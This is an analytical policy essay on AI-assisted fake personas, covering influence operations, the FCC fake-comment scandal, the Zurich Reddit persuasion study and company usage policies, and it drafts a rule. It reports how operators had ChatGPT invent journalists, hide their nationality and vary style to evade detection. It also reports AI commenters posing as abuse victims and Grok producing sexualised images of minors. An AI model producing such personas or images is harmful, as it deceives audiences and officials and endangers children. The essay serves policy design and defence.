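Suppose 1,000 real residents write to a council about a planned data centre, and 400 of them oppose it. One opponent then sends 500 more letters from invented residents. Each letter states the centre's electricity use correctly and asks the council to vote no. The share of letters against the centre becomes

(400 + 500) / (1,000 + 500) = 60 percent.

The false signatures make the council think 500 more people cared enough to write than actually did, though a fact-checker would find nothing wrong in the text of the letters. This harms the 600 real supporters, who were the majority but now look like the minority.

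The number of reports also matters when officials are trying to find out what happened. Suppose they think each independent report of a smell near a chemical plant doubles the odds of a leak. Ten such reports then multiply the odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. If one resident smelled something and reported it under ten names, the officials should only have doubled the odds. Real reports are rarely fully independent, since neighbours talk to each other, but counting invented neighbours still makes the estimate too high.

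Apparent support can attract real support. In *Social Influence Bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) studied 101,281 comments on a news site and gave a random selection of them one positive vote as soon as they appeared. Those comments ended up with ratings about 25 percent higher than untouched comments. Comments that started with a fake negative vote recovered, because other readers corrected it. The experiment measured ratings, which are probably much easier to shift than someone's view of a data centre.

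The company building the data centre might also repeat its message in five hundred advertisements, but residents can see that they come from the company and discount them accordingly.

### Journalists and experts who do not exist

On 8 October 2026 OpenAI published *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, about two covert political campaigns whose accounts it had banned. The operators of one campaign, from Iran, invented seven journalists and placed almost 100 articles under their names, mainly about the war between the United States and Iran, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026).

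*Iran's Borrowed Faces* (Mina, 2026) describes how the operators asked ChatGPT to assess a draft against a publication's submission guidelines, approved its revisions and had it write the email to the editor. They also had it write a biography for "Michael Harrison", who had profiles on Medium, X and Facebook. An editor who looked him up could have found several accounts that seemed to confirm one another. A column by "Ervin B. Hoskins" reached the Port St. Joe Star, a weekly newspaper in Florida, through PeaceVoice, an organisation that had supplied the paper with articles for years. The publisher found the column thoughtful and did not check who had written it.

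Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the articles appeared in about a dozen outlets. One of these had nearly two million Facebook followers, but nobody has published how many people read the articles. The operators also generated batches of social media comments, which drew few views or replies.

OpenAI could see the operators' prompts, most of them in Persian. Outsiders had fewer clues. Hoskins was supposedly American, but the transparency information on his social media accounts pointed to Iran. According to Iran Journal's *Erfundene Journalisten* (2026), the name Michael Harrison had already come up in March, when Meta stopped an Iranian campaign. The operation kept placing articles until October.

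As Mina points out, the arguments weren't necessarily false. A reader can judge a criticism of American policy without knowing who wrote it. But "American freelance writer" suggested a critic with no side in the war, and seven names made one operator look like seven commentators. OpenAI thought a commercial firm had probably run the campaign for a client, but could not identify the firm.

The second campaign came from Russia and targeted Latin America. Its operators ran a "Social Research Center" through an invented woman, Mia Clark, and recruited local people to do the research. OpenAI believes these employees did not know who they were working for, and much of what the centre published seems to have been their original work. A sponsor unknown to both readers and researchers thus gained credibility from honest research.

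The campaign's widest effect came from impersonating a real public body, which ordinary impersonation rules already forbid, and did not involve Mia Clark. The operators said they had emailed schools in Lima in the name of the regional education authority, telling them to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist whose movement killed Poles and Jews in the Second World War. A Peruvian outlet reported that one such event took place, and a Polish member of the European Parliament reacted to the news.

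An operation that OpenAI had exposed six weeks earlier, in *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), also relied mainly on real people's names. The International Burke Institute calls itself an expert community based in Israel and publishes a "sovereignty index" that flatters Russia. Its website listed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among its experts. OpenAI checked 36 articles linked to the listed experts, including one on migration that the site credited to an Australian professor of food science, and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere.

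Fortune (2026) found a listed author who had not known the site was using her name, and others who had died before the institute existed. Brandt adds in *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* that the list included at least three current and former experts from her own organisation, the Council on Foreign Relations, who had never heard of the institute. The institute rejects the claim that it isn't a legitimate think tank.

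Under the decision procedure, the ordinary likeness rules cover all these people. Invented people had only peripheral roles in the operation. Some of the accounts promoting the institute posed as everyday users, and Meta found attempts to place research papers by fictitious authors on real academic hosting sites. ChatGPT wrote promotional posts, under instructions to hide any sign that the writer was Russian, but it wrote none of the website's articles. OpenAI uncovered the rest of the operation by investigating those posts and following them to the site. Most of the posts had few views, though the operators' Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each.

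Businesses do this too. In July 2026 the journalist Maggie Harrison Dupré received an email from a publicist named June Barton offering her an interview with the founder of a wellness app. *A PR Firm Is Using Fake Publicists With AI-Generated Headshots* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes how she enlarged Barton's photograph and found the watermark of a site that generates faces. Barton's web address led to Movchan Agency, a British public relations firm that was using a roster of fake publicists. The app was real, and its founder said he had not known about the practice. A journalist loses little if the facts in such an email are true, but she has nobody to hold responsible if they are false.

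Invented journalists can also deceive the people they interview. Tom's Hardware reported on The Wire by Acutus, a news site it linked to an OpenAI super PAC (a political committee that can raise unlimited money). The site had published 94 articles and used bots to collect quotes from real people under fake bylines. One recipient became suspicious because the questions were loaded and the only interview offered was in writing. People decide what to tell a reporter partly based on the reporter's identity and employer, so these sources were deceived even if the site quoted them accurately.

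### Stolen names and invented names

The best-documented case of false public comment happened before chatbots could write convincing letters. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telecoms, proposed to repeal the net neutrality rules that stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites. The FCC received more than 22 million comments. The New York Attorney General's office found that nearly 18 million were fake, as Arbel (2021) reported for the Associated Press.

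The broadband industry paid for a repeal campaign that produced about 8.5 million of the fake comments. The campaign's contractors used lead generators, companies that collect people's contact details for marketers. The lead generators were supposed to find people who agreed with repeal, but mostly copied names they already had. beSpacific's *Fake Comments* quotes the Attorney General's example of a comment urging the FCC to repeal the rules, filed under the name of Kenneth Langsam of Nassau, New York, seven years after he had died.

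Another 9.3 million fake comments supported net neutrality under invented names. One college student in California apparently submitted about 7.7 million of these, according to The Daily Beast's *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality*. He needed only a program that made up names and addresses and submitted the comments automatically.

Both kinds of fake did the same damage to the count. They supported opposite sides and nearly cancelled out, but an official could no longer tell from the totals what the public thought. However, someone whose name a company has stolen can find it in the public record, be horrified and complain, while nobody could complain on behalf of the student's 7.7 million invented people.

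The penalties followed the stolen names. Three lead generators settled in 2021: Fluent, Opt-Intelligence and React2Media. They were responsible for more than 5.3 million fake comments and agreed to pay more than $4.4 million, according to Route Fifty's *3 Companies Settle Over Millions of Fake Comments* (2021). That works out at

$4,400,000 / 5,300,000 ≈ $0.83 per comment.

Three more companies, LCX, Lead ID and Ifficient, settled two years later for a total of $615,000 (Insurance Journal, 2023). The broadband companies that had paid for the campaign owed nothing. According to Law&Crime, the Attorney General's office said their conduct raised "serious concerns" but had not found that they broke New York law. None of these settlements was with the student, whose program had produced more fake comments than the first three companies combined.

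A rule that depends on stolen identity would therefore have missed about half of the fakes. The client who wanted the comments would also have escaped a rule that covers only the company sending them. In 2021, Farrell and Schneier argued in *Grassroots’ Bot Campaigns are Coming* that investigators had caught the scheme because it was relatively crude, and that AI could produce comments that seemed genuine. With AI, the student could now easily give each invented citizen a job, a grievance and a writing style.

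### What experiments have found

Officials answer letters written by AI. Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner, political scientists at Cornell University, reported the main experiment on this in *The potential impact of emerging technologies on democratic representation* (2023). In 2020 they gave GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, sample letters on six issues, including gun control and reproductive rights, and had it write hundreds more from the left and the right. They sent about 35,000 emails, some written by people and some by the model, to roughly 7,200 state legislators. The legislators replied to both kinds at about the same rate on three issues, and replied to the AI-written letters about two percentage points less often on the other three.

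A reply means that somebody in the office thought the letter deserved one, not that the legislator changed a vote, and an office may send everyone the same paragraph. The experiment also tested only whether a letter passes as a constituent's. The harm comes from sending letters in the names of constituents who don't exist, and a real constituent who gets help with her grammar harms nobody.

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people explain an opinion and award a "delta" to anyone who changes it. In some comments the AI posed as a male rape victim, a counsellor who worked with abuse survivors, or a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. The team compared three methods. According to its draft paper, an AI that used only the post earned deltas 17 percent of the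 time, one that also used personal details a second model had guessed from the user's history earned them 18 percent of the time, and one trained on comments that had earned deltas did so 9 percent of the time. The rate for human commenters was about 3 percent.

The forum's moderators were furious when the team told them about the experiment afterwards. Their rules forbade undisclosed AI comments, and people had been talking to invented characters about painful experiences. The researchers replied that they had checked each comment for harm before posting it, that the subject was important and that telling people would have spoiled the test. The university's ethics committee had advised them to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the forum's rules, but its advice wasn't binding. Reddit threatened legal action, the university gave the lead researcher a formal warning, and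 the team decided not to publish.

The moderators had the better argument. They pointed out that OpenAI had measured persuasion using old posts from the same forum, without showing its users any replies. The Zurich study also never compared comments from invented people with the same arguments from an openly artificial commenter, so nobody can tell whether the false identities persuaded anyone, which is what a drafter most needs to know. The study should still interest model developers, because the team falsely told the AI in its instructions that the users had given informed consent.

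More recently, *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026) warns of swarms of AI characters that keep a stable identity and memory, vary their tone, respond to real users and pursue a shared goal with little supervision. The main danger it describes is a false consensus that real people then adopt. The article is a forecast with policy proposals and reports no experiment of its own.

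*Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Ye and colleagues, 2025) simulated a social network in which some AI agents promoted a campaign while others behaved like ordinary users. Telling the campaigning agents who their teammates were produced nearly as much coordination as letting them discuss strategy and vote on it. No real person read the posts, so the experiment can't show that coordinated agents persuade anybody. It suggests that an operator may not have to write a script, and a rule based on scripts or identical wording would miss an operator who didn't.

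### How much of this works?

Many of these campaigns reach hardly anyone. In *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026), OpenAI reported no evidence that campaigns by operators probably based in China had spread meaningfully beyond the operators' own accounts. Their invented characters included immigrants, workers, students and mothers, according to OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026), and one campaign amplified existing public worries about energy prices. Ben Nimmo, who investigated such operations for OpenAI, told Michigan Public (2024) that AI helps with volume and translation but doesn't solve the main problem of getting the material in front of people in a credible way.

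Investigators rate the reach of influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), OpenAI put the Iranian comments in Category 2, the articles by invented journalists in Category 4 and the Russian operation in Category 5, its highest rating so far. It put the Burke Institute at the lower end of Category 3. Bot Mutiny adds that, across 30 operations, those that got material into real media outlets tended to reach further than those that relied on fake accounts, so one believable invented journalist may be more useful to an operator than many sockpuppets.

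These ratings have limits. OpenAI sees only the operators who use its products, outsiders can't check most of its evidence, and operators exaggerate to please their bosses. The Russian team, for example, took credit for events it had nothing to do with. More importantly, the scale measures how far a message travelled but not whether it changed anyone's mind, which DiResta (2026) treats as an open question in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*.

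The best test of an older campaign, by Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023), found no meaningful link between seeing the campaign's posts and changes in attitudes or voting. The researchers combined survey answers with the Twitter feeds of Americans who might have seen posts from Russia's Internet Research Agency during the 2016 election. One percent of users, mostly strong Republicans, accounted for 70 percent of the exposure. The agency's trolls worked by hand, so the result may not hold for AI characters that answer each reader individually, but anyone who claims a large effect on elections should have to produce the evidence.

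The sceptics' case is weaker where officials count public comments. The 18 million fake comments made the FCC's totals useless without having to persuade anyone. Their practical effect is still uncertain, because the FCC's chairman, Ajit Pai, had said that the number of comments mattered less than their substance, and the commission repealed the net neutrality rules anyway.

### Anonymous speech and bot laws

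A law that made everyone speak under a real name would stop most sockpuppets, but it would also silence people with good reasons to stay anonymous. Hamilton, Madison and Jay argued for the US Constitution under the shared name "Publius". In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), a case about leaflets opposing a school tax, the Supreme Court reasoned that a private citizen's name does little to help readers judge her message if they don't know her. Ohio said that its ban on anonymous campaign leaflets prevented fraud, but the ban also covered entirely true leaflets, and the state had other laws against false ones.

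That reasoning doesn't apply to the false economist, because readers do rely on his qualifications. But an American legislature can't simply ban false credentials. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals, partly because it applied even when the lie gained the speaker nothing and hurt nobody. A law that, like fraud law, covers only lies that harm the people who rely on them is more likely to survive a court challenge.

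The Court has been more willing to allow identification where the state is counting people. In *Doe v. Reed* (2010), it held that Washington State could generally disclose who had signed a referendum petition, because disclosure helps catch invalid and fraudulent signatures. Comments to a federal agency fall somewhere between a petition and a leaflet. They aren't votes, and agencies accept anonymous comments. An agency that wants to report how many citizens support a proposal could ask commenters to confirm privately that they are real people, and still consider the arguments in anonymous comments.

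California's bot disclosure law, in force since July 2019, forbids using a bot to mislead someone online about its artificial identity. It applies only if the person using the bot intends both to deceive the other person about the content of the message and to sell something or influence a vote in an election. Anyone who clearly discloses the bot is not liable. The law defines a bot as an account whose posts are all or nearly all automated.

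Almost none of the cases above fit. The Iranian operators sent their own emails, so Hoskins wasn't a bot. The FCC comments concerned a regulation, not an election. Everything in the 500 letters about the data centre is true, so they deceive nobody about their content.

The EU's AI Act requires suppliers to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI. It also requires labels on AI-written text about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it. A newspaper that edits and publishes a Hoskins column could well meet both conditions.

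Even if everyone obeyed a labelling rule, the label would show readers only that software had helped write the column, not that Hoskins was invented or that someone in Iran controlled him and six colleagues. Many real columnists now use AI, so the label would hardly distinguish him from them. The US Foreign Agents Registration Act comes closer to addressing the problem, because it requires people who do political work in the United States for a foreign principal to register and label their material. But it covers only work for foreign principals, and it is hard to enforce against someone in Tehran.

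### The rule

An AI company's rule should therefore ignore whether software wrote the words and ask who controls the speaker and what the speaker claims to be:

> Do not create or run invented people who pose as independent voices when one person or organisation controls them. Do not give an invented person qualifications, a job or first-hand experience that an audience is meant to rely on as real.

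A ban has to be justified by what would happen without it. Without this one, people who speak for themselves in public debates would count for less, by an unknown amount, because invented people would outnumber them or claim authority they haven't earned. Evidence such as the 2017 comments and the Iranian articles shows that operators do this and sometimes get past editors and officials, but it doesn't show how much anyone's opinion changes. That is enough for a company to refuse the work, though a legislator who wants criminal penalties should need more.

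Under the first part, the model should decline to write fifty comments on a proposed regulation in the voices of fifty different citizens, whichever side they take and however accurate they are. It can offer to write one strong comment in the user's own name. The second part covers the economist, and also a biography of a nonexistent journalist that the user wants for a pitch to an editor. Instructions to vary the style so that nobody connects the accounts, or to hide the writer's nationality, are strong evidence that the user intends to deceive people. The model usually can't detect a campaign from a request for one comment, and an operator can make five hundred such requests separately, so the company also has to look for patterns across an account's history.

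The rule allows pen names because a novelist or blogger who uses one still appears to be only one person. She may also use an AI-made portrait if she doesn't want her face online. Someone can keep one account for work and another for politics, as long as the two don't support each other in the same argument. Wikipedia has long had a similar rule, which allows some second accounts but forbids using them to create an illusion of support.

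McIntyre's case is closer than it looks, because the name "Concerned Parents and Tax Payers" suggested a group. But nobody was counting signatures on leaflets, and she made no claim that depended on how many people were concerned. The rule should allow what she did. It would apply if she had invented forty parents and sent the school board letters in their names.

A whistleblower can hide her name without inventing a qualification. Suppose a nurse wants to reveal that her hospital is reusing equipment meant for one patient. The model can help her write as "a nurse at a large hospital", and can change her age or remove details that would identify her. It shouldn't call her a surgeon or invent a second nurse who saw the same thing. It can't check that she is a nurse, so it will sometimes help a liar, but demanding proof would drive away the people who most need help.

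The 2011 blog *A Gay Girl in Damascus* shows why the rule should cover false claims of first-hand experience. Its author, Amina Arraf, was supposedly a lesbian living in Syria during the uprising, and readers around the world campaigned for her release when the blog reported that armed men had seized her. Tom MacMaster, an American student in Edinburgh, had invented her. He used a single pen name and did not fake a crowd. The text would have been harmless as a novel, but presented as real experience, it led Syrian activists to spend time and take risks looking for her while the government was arresting real people.

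A campaign group, such as a charity, may ask a model to write a letter for its supporters to sign, because each signature belongs to a real person who agreed to it, and an official who counts the signatures gets the right number. The model can also help each supporter add their own reasons. It shouldn't write three hundred different personal stories for the group to hand out, because most of the people who signed them would be claiming experiences they never had.

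Disclosed simulations are allowed too. A town planner can rehearse a hostile public meeting with thirty invented residents, a researcher can fill a closed network with AI agents, as Orlando and colleagues did, and a political campaign can test a leaflet on synthetic voters. But if the campaign publishes the result as a survey of 1,000 people, it passes off invented voters as real ones. Researchers studying how undisclosed characters affect real people should recruit volunteers, tell them beforehand that some speakers may be artificial, and tell them afterwards which ones were. A model asked to help with something like the Zurich experiment shouldn't accept a bare assurance that everyone on a public forum has consented, because strangers who happen to read the forum can't have.

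## Write the definition and compare it with published policies

A company that adopts these rules still has to combine them into one text that users, reviewers and the model can follow. The published policies of large AI companies are a good place to start, because they show where a user could still object that nobody real was involved.

Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) distinguishes an acceptable use policy, which binds users, from a model behaviour policy, which governs what the model produces. Behaviour policies usually cover more. For example, many developers train their models to be polite but don't forbid users to generate something rude. The paper also reports that many developers use training to make outputs that break the usage policy less likely, so training may miss whatever the policy omits.

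### Five companies' wording

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) took effect on 20 November and Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) on 12 November. The policy of SpaceXSI (2026), formerly xAI, dates from 14 August, and Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) from 17 December 2024. Meta's *Acceptable Use Policy* for Llama 3 is undated, and its *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* repeats the same wording on fake reviews and impersonation. Both cover older models that people can download. Customers who use Meta's newer Muse models through its online service must follow a separate policy, according to the August 2026 terms reproduced by ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to such documents.

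| Company | Sexual content, fictional minors | Sexual content, invented adults | Invented reviewers or endorsers | Invented supporters or experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Banned "including in fictional settings" | Banned, like all sexually explicit content | Banned by name | Sockpuppets and astroturfing banned by name, as are false credentials |
| OpenAI | Sexualising children and underage sexual roleplay banned | No specific rule; the ban on non-consensual content needs a real person | General ban on deceit and fraud | General ban on deceit; political campaigning and lobbying banned |
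| Google | Content relating to child sexual abuse banned; fiction not mentioned | Banned if made for pornography or sexual gratification | General ban on deceptive actions | False expertise banned in sensitive areas; the impersonation rule needs a real person |
| SpaceXSI | Sexualising children banned; fiction not mentioned | The rules need a real person | Fabricated identities and endorsements banned | Fabricated identities and credentials banned, as are fake accounts |
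| Meta (Llama) | Child exploitation banned; fiction not mentioned | No specific rule | Banned by name | "Fake online engagement" banned; the impersonation rule needs a real person |

None of the five policies states that a sexualised child must be real for its ban to apply, but only Anthropic's explicitly mentions fiction. OpenAI bans CSAM "whether or not any portion is AI generated", which leaves open whether the child must be real, though its ban on underage roleplay suggests that it means to include invented children. Mentioning fiction is particularly important for Anthropic because its model Claude mostly writes text and, according to Anthropic, doesn't produce photorealistic images or video, but a company with an image generator needs to mention it at least as much.

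The companies disagree most about invented adults. Anthropic and Google ban pornography whoever appears in it. SpaceXSI bans "depicting likenesses of persons in a pornographic manner" as an example under a rule about privacy and the right of publicity, so the ban doesn't seem to cover invented adults, who have neither.

SpaceXSI's wording follows earlier problems with xAI's chatbot Grok. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* describes users giving Grok photographs of women and asking it to undress them. In early January 2026 Grok also made images of minors in minimal clothing, in apparent violation of its maker's policy, according to Bloomberg Law's *Grok Sexual Images Draw Rebuke, France Flags Content as Illegal* (2026). Two weeks later, Bloomberg Law's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) reported that the company had stopped Grok from editing pictures of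 real people to put them in revealing clothing. The August policy bans "undressing or nudifying real persons" by name. That is a sensible limit for adults, but for children the policy relies entirely on the general ban on sexualising them, which was already there when Grok made the images of minors.

Published policies can also differ from a company's instructions to its staff. Dawn's *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold sensual chats with kids* describes an internal Meta document that allowed a chatbot to praise a shirtless eight-year-old's body in romantic terms. Meta said the examples were erroneous and inconsistent with its policies, and removed them. A drafter should therefore use one definition in the public policy, the reviewers' manual and the model's instructions.

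Anthropic's text on fake reviewers and supporters is the most detailed. An old version banned "deceptive or misleading comments or reviews". A later version of the *Usage Policy* banned misleading fake personas only if the user acted "without consent or legal right". That qualifier makes sense for impersonating a real person but not for inventing one. The current text drops it, and the test is now whether the persona misleads people about who is speaking, how many people hold a view, or whether they are talking to a human.

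Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) explains that the company had seen state media outlets, propaganda offices and commercial firms use Claude to run networks of fake accounts and fabricated news sites. Its rules against this had been scattered across sections on elections, fraud, privacy and disinformation. The new section combines them and covers both commercial and political deception. This is better because a seller who invents two hundred customers is doing much the same thing as a lobbyist who invents two hundred residents.

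A complaint procedure can require the person depicted to be real even if the policy doesn't. Google has a form for people whose likeness another user has generated or altered without their consent. The complainant must be an adult in a region where Google can verify identity with a selfie. Nobody can pass that check for an invented person, so Google needs another way for people to complain when they have lost money to a fake identity.

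No company has a rule on invented members of real groups. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* comes closest by banning "deceptive or misleading information about a group", which could cover the food-stamp videos.

### Three lists used to build safety tests

Developers often test models against a taxonomy, a list of harms sorted into categories. If the list has no category for invented people, the tests may never include a case about them.

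In *Generative AI Misuse*, Marchal and colleagues (2024) sorted about 200 incidents that the media reported between January 2023 and March 2024. Their sockpuppeting category covers synthetic online personas and doesn't require a real person. Their categories for impersonation and non-consensual intimate imagery do require one, and they define the latter by the use of an adult's likeness. Zeng and colleagues (2024) drew the 314 risk categories in AIR 2024 from eight government policies and sixteen company policies. MLCommons, an industry consortium, released AILuminate in December 2024 with only twelve hazard categories.

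| Taxonomy | Fictional minors | Invented adults | Invented reviewers | Invented supporters or experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marchal and colleagues | Child sexual material, with no requirement that the child exist | Needs a real person | No separate category; sockpuppeting may fit | Sockpuppeting |
| AIR 2024 | Child sexual abuse | Adult and erotic content, with or without a real person | Fake reviews, as a form of fake engagement | Fake grassroots support, as a form of fake engagement |
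| AILuminate | Child sexual exploitation | Sexual content, with or without a real person | No separate category; fraud may fit | No separate category |

The two papers describe the situation in early 2024. MLCommons has since revised AILuminate, and version 1.1 added French in 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have rewritten their policies since Zeng and colleagues collected them, so a test built on AIR 2024 may check models against rules the companies no longer use.

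A more current list can come from users. In *Move Fast and Mend Things*, Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search 5.7 million Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026. They kept 575,000 that appeared to describe AI harms and sorted them into 12 categories with 47 subdivisions. In a check of 50 of the kept posts, only 70 percent described an AI harm. The method picks up new complaints quickly, such as grief when a company shuts down an AI companion. But it misses harms that people don't notice, such as when an invented reviewer leads a shopper to choose a worse kettle. A drafter needs both kinds of list, but the experts' list is more useful for diffuse harm.

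### A draft definition

In the proposed usage policy below, "invented person" means a fabricated person. The ordinary likeness rules still apply to any content that involves a real person.

> Do not use our models to do any of the following:
>
> 1. Apparent child: make a sexual image of anyone who looks like a child or whom the request presents as a child, or describe such a child in a way meant to arouse, whether or not the child exists.
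> 2. False reliance: present an invented person as real to someone whose decision is likely to depend on the invented person's existence, experience or qualifications.
> 3. False crowd: present invented people as independent of one another, or of whoever controls them, to an audience likely to care how many separate people are speaking.
> 4. False witness: make realistic content that presents an invented person as real and uses that person's traits, words or actions as evidence about a real group.

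A "decision" includes buying, hiring, donating, meeting someone and publishing an article, as the editor who ran the column by "Ervin B. Hoskins" did. Merely believing something doesn't count, because the rule would then forbid every tall story told online.

| Part | Interest it protects | What the user must know | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apparent child | The safety of real children, whom a model can't tell from invented ones | Nothing beyond what the request or picture shows | In text only: survivors' accounts, education, and fiction that doesn't sexualise the child |
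| False reliance | The money, time and safety of whoever relies on the person | That someone is likely to rely on the person | Disclosed fiction and simulation, disguises for real speakers, approved tests |
| False crowd | The fair weight of people who speak for themselves | That the audience is likely to think the voices are separate | Pen names, accounts that don't support each other, letters that real supporters sign |
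| False witness | The group's standing and safety, and the audience's knowledge of it | That the audience is likely to take the person as real | Labelled satire and fiction, true testimony behind a disclosed synthetic face |

In the three parts about deception, "know" includes "should have known", as it does in the federal review rule for businesses that buy reviews. The model can judge only from the request and the conversation, and it should decline if they indicate that deception is likely.

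A company should close a user's account or report him to the authorities only after a reviewer finds that he knew what he was doing. A man who asks for a picture of a 30-year-old woman and gets one who looks 15 has done nothing wrong, so the company should withhold the picture and take no action against him.

### The case against each part

The apparent-child rule is defensible for images because a company can't tell which children are real. That outweighs the objections that the evidence on escalation is weak and that "looks like a child" is vague and will sometimes block pictures of adults. The rule on text is harder to defend, because "meant to arouse" requires someone to judge a writer's purpose, and a cautious company will refuse too much. A reviewer should therefore look at how the passage describes the child and ignore how disturbing the subject is.

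One objection to false reliance is that it forbids useful lies. For a study published in 2004, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent about 5,000 invented CVs in response to job advertisements in Boston and Chicago. Applicants with names typical of white Americans got about 50 percent more calls than applicants with names typical of Black Americans. The employers relied on the applicants being real, and the study would not have worked if they had known otherwise. American law also protects some tests of this kind. In *Havens Realty v. Coleman* (1982), the Supreme Court let a Black woman sue a landlord who had falsely told her that no flats were available, even though she was only posing as a renter to test for discrimination.

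Cases like these are why the definition needs its exception for approved tests. To qualify, a test should examine how the people deceived make a decision, do them little harm, and have the approval of an ethics committee or a public authority. An employer who spends a few minutes on an invented CV loses far less than someone who confides in an invented abuse survivor, as users of r/ChangeMyView did. But the exception favours universities over a tenant with a grievance who has no committee to approve her test. She could instead ask real friends to apply for the flat, without inventing anyone.

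The false-crowd rule would hurt some people whom most readers would want to help. Suppose a critic of a dictatorship runs four accounts under different names so that the police can't silence him by closing one. His readers think he is four people. He could disclose that one person writes all four accounts without giving his name, but that would make it easier for the police to find the others. The rule covers him anyway because a model can't distinguish him from an operator who works for the police and runs four accounts posing as loyal citizens. The word "controls" is also vague. A sensible reading is that one party decides what the voices will say. This would include an agency with a script but not a union that suggests points for its members' letters.

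False witness has the weakest support of the four. Political argument has always used typical figures, such as the struggling farmer or the idle official, and "evidence about a real group" could describe much campaign advertising. If this were a law, an American court might well strike it down. The evidence of harm is also thin, because it rests largely on a single experiment by Gilliam. The best defence of the rule is that it restricts so little, since a campaigner can still make the same claim in her own words, interview a real person or label the invented one. Even so, a company that wants a shorter policy should drop this part first and rely on labels.

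All four parts of the definition give a few private companies power over speech, and a novelist refused by every large model can't appeal to the First Amendment. Companies can reduce this problem by publishing the full definition with examples and by letting users contest decisions, which OpenAI does when it enforces its policy. Neither step would help if the rule were too broad, which is the main reason for tying each part to someone who is harmed.

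### Eight cases

The table applies the draft to eight requests and compares it with a one-line alternative, "Do not create deceptive personas."

| Request | Draft definition | "Deceptive personas" ban |
|---|---|---|
| A novelist's character who cheats widows | Allowed | Allowed, if the model sees that only other characters are deceived |
| An angry made-up customer for a sales exercise | Allowed | Allowed |
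| A synthetic patient record | Allowed for testing software; false reliance if sent to an insurer | Unclear, because a record may not count as a persona |
| A dating profile for an invented woman | False reliance | Banned |
| An invented job applicant | False reliance, except in an approved test | Banned, tests included |
| An invented nurse on a clinic's "meet our team" page | False reliance | Banned |
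| An invented 13-year-old for a police sting | False reliance, unless the company has approved the police force | Banned |
| One invented farm worker built from five real interviews | False witness, unless disclosed | Unclear |

The patient record shows why use matters more than content. A hospital testing new software needs thousands of records with plausible ages, allergies and blood pressures, and inventing them protects real patients' privacy. Submitting the same record with an insurance claim, or as data from a drug trial participant, is fraud. The model should help with the software test and mark every record as synthetic in a field that stays with the record, since files tend to be kept after the project ends.

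The user who wants the dating profile may say that he only wants to see what men write to attractive women. The men still spend time writing to somebody who doesn't exist, and some will travel to meet her. The rule doesn't cover a shy man who has a model improve his own profile, because he is a real person. It also doesn't cover a woman who uses her own photograph with an invented first name until she trusts a match, because her matches are deciding whether to meet a real person.

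An invented nurse beside an article on flu is no worse than the stock photographs of models that clinics have long used on their websites. But when a clinic puts her on a page headed "meet our team", with a name and fifteen years' experience in paediatrics, it tells parents that a qualified person works there, and they may choose the clinic because of her.

The police sting is the hardest of the eight cases. An officer who poses as a child online may catch a man before he meets a real child, and she needs only an ordinary, non-sexual portrait to do it. But abusers also pose as children to befriend them, and they would type the same request. Anthropic bans content designed to impersonate a minor as a form of grooming, and OpenAI requires its own review and approval for law enforcement uses. A separate approval process is the right solution because it checks the police force's identity outside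 the conversation. The model should decline the request in an ordinary chat, however convincing the officer sounds. No approval should cover sexual pictures of the invented child.

The farm worker, "Maria", is a composite of five people a reporter interviewed, shown with an AI-made portrait. Everything in her story happened to at least one of them, but readers will think that one woman lost her wages, home and health in a single summer. That may not have happened to anyone, and readers will judge farm work by it. The reporter can say that Maria combines five people, or quote each of them separately under a changed name.

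### Would one general ban do?

Users will remember the one-line ban, and it covers schemes that no drafter has thought of yet. A policy with four detailed parts encourages people to look for cases that fall between them. OpenAI's ban on "deceit, fraud, scams, spam, or impersonation" is similar to the one-line ban and probably covers the dating profile and the invented nurse without mentioning either.

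The ban's worst failure is that it misses the most serious case, a sexual picture of an invented child, when the picture is clearly labelled as AI-made and so deceives nobody. A company would need a separate rule for such pictures anyway. The ban also catches too much, because it applies regardless of who is harmed. The whistleblowing nurse who changes her age to protect herself and the researcher testing employers for racism have both created deceptive personas. A model trained only on this one-line ban would have to guess which of these personas its makers meant to prohibit.

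Anthropic's usage policy used to forbid all lobbying and campaign content. The company narrowed the ban in 2025 because it had also blocked legitimate work, and now concentrates on deceptive political uses. This is one company's experience with a different subject, but a ban on deceptive personas would probably also have to be narrowed, with exceptions added in response to complaints.

A company could combine the two approaches by keeping the four parts and adding a general sentence for schemes that none of them covers: "Do not use an invented person to deceive someone in a way that leaves them worse off." The requirement that someone be left worse off matters most, because a reviewer must then name that person before refusing.

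## Train a model to apply the rule

A model usually has to decide from one request, whereas a human reviewer applying the definition can look through a user's history and visit the page where the text appeared. Suppose four users each ask for a short biography of Carol Finch, a 58-year-old retired nurse from Hull. One wants it for a novel, one for a staff training exercise, one for a profile on a review site, and one to go with a comment on a planned bypass.

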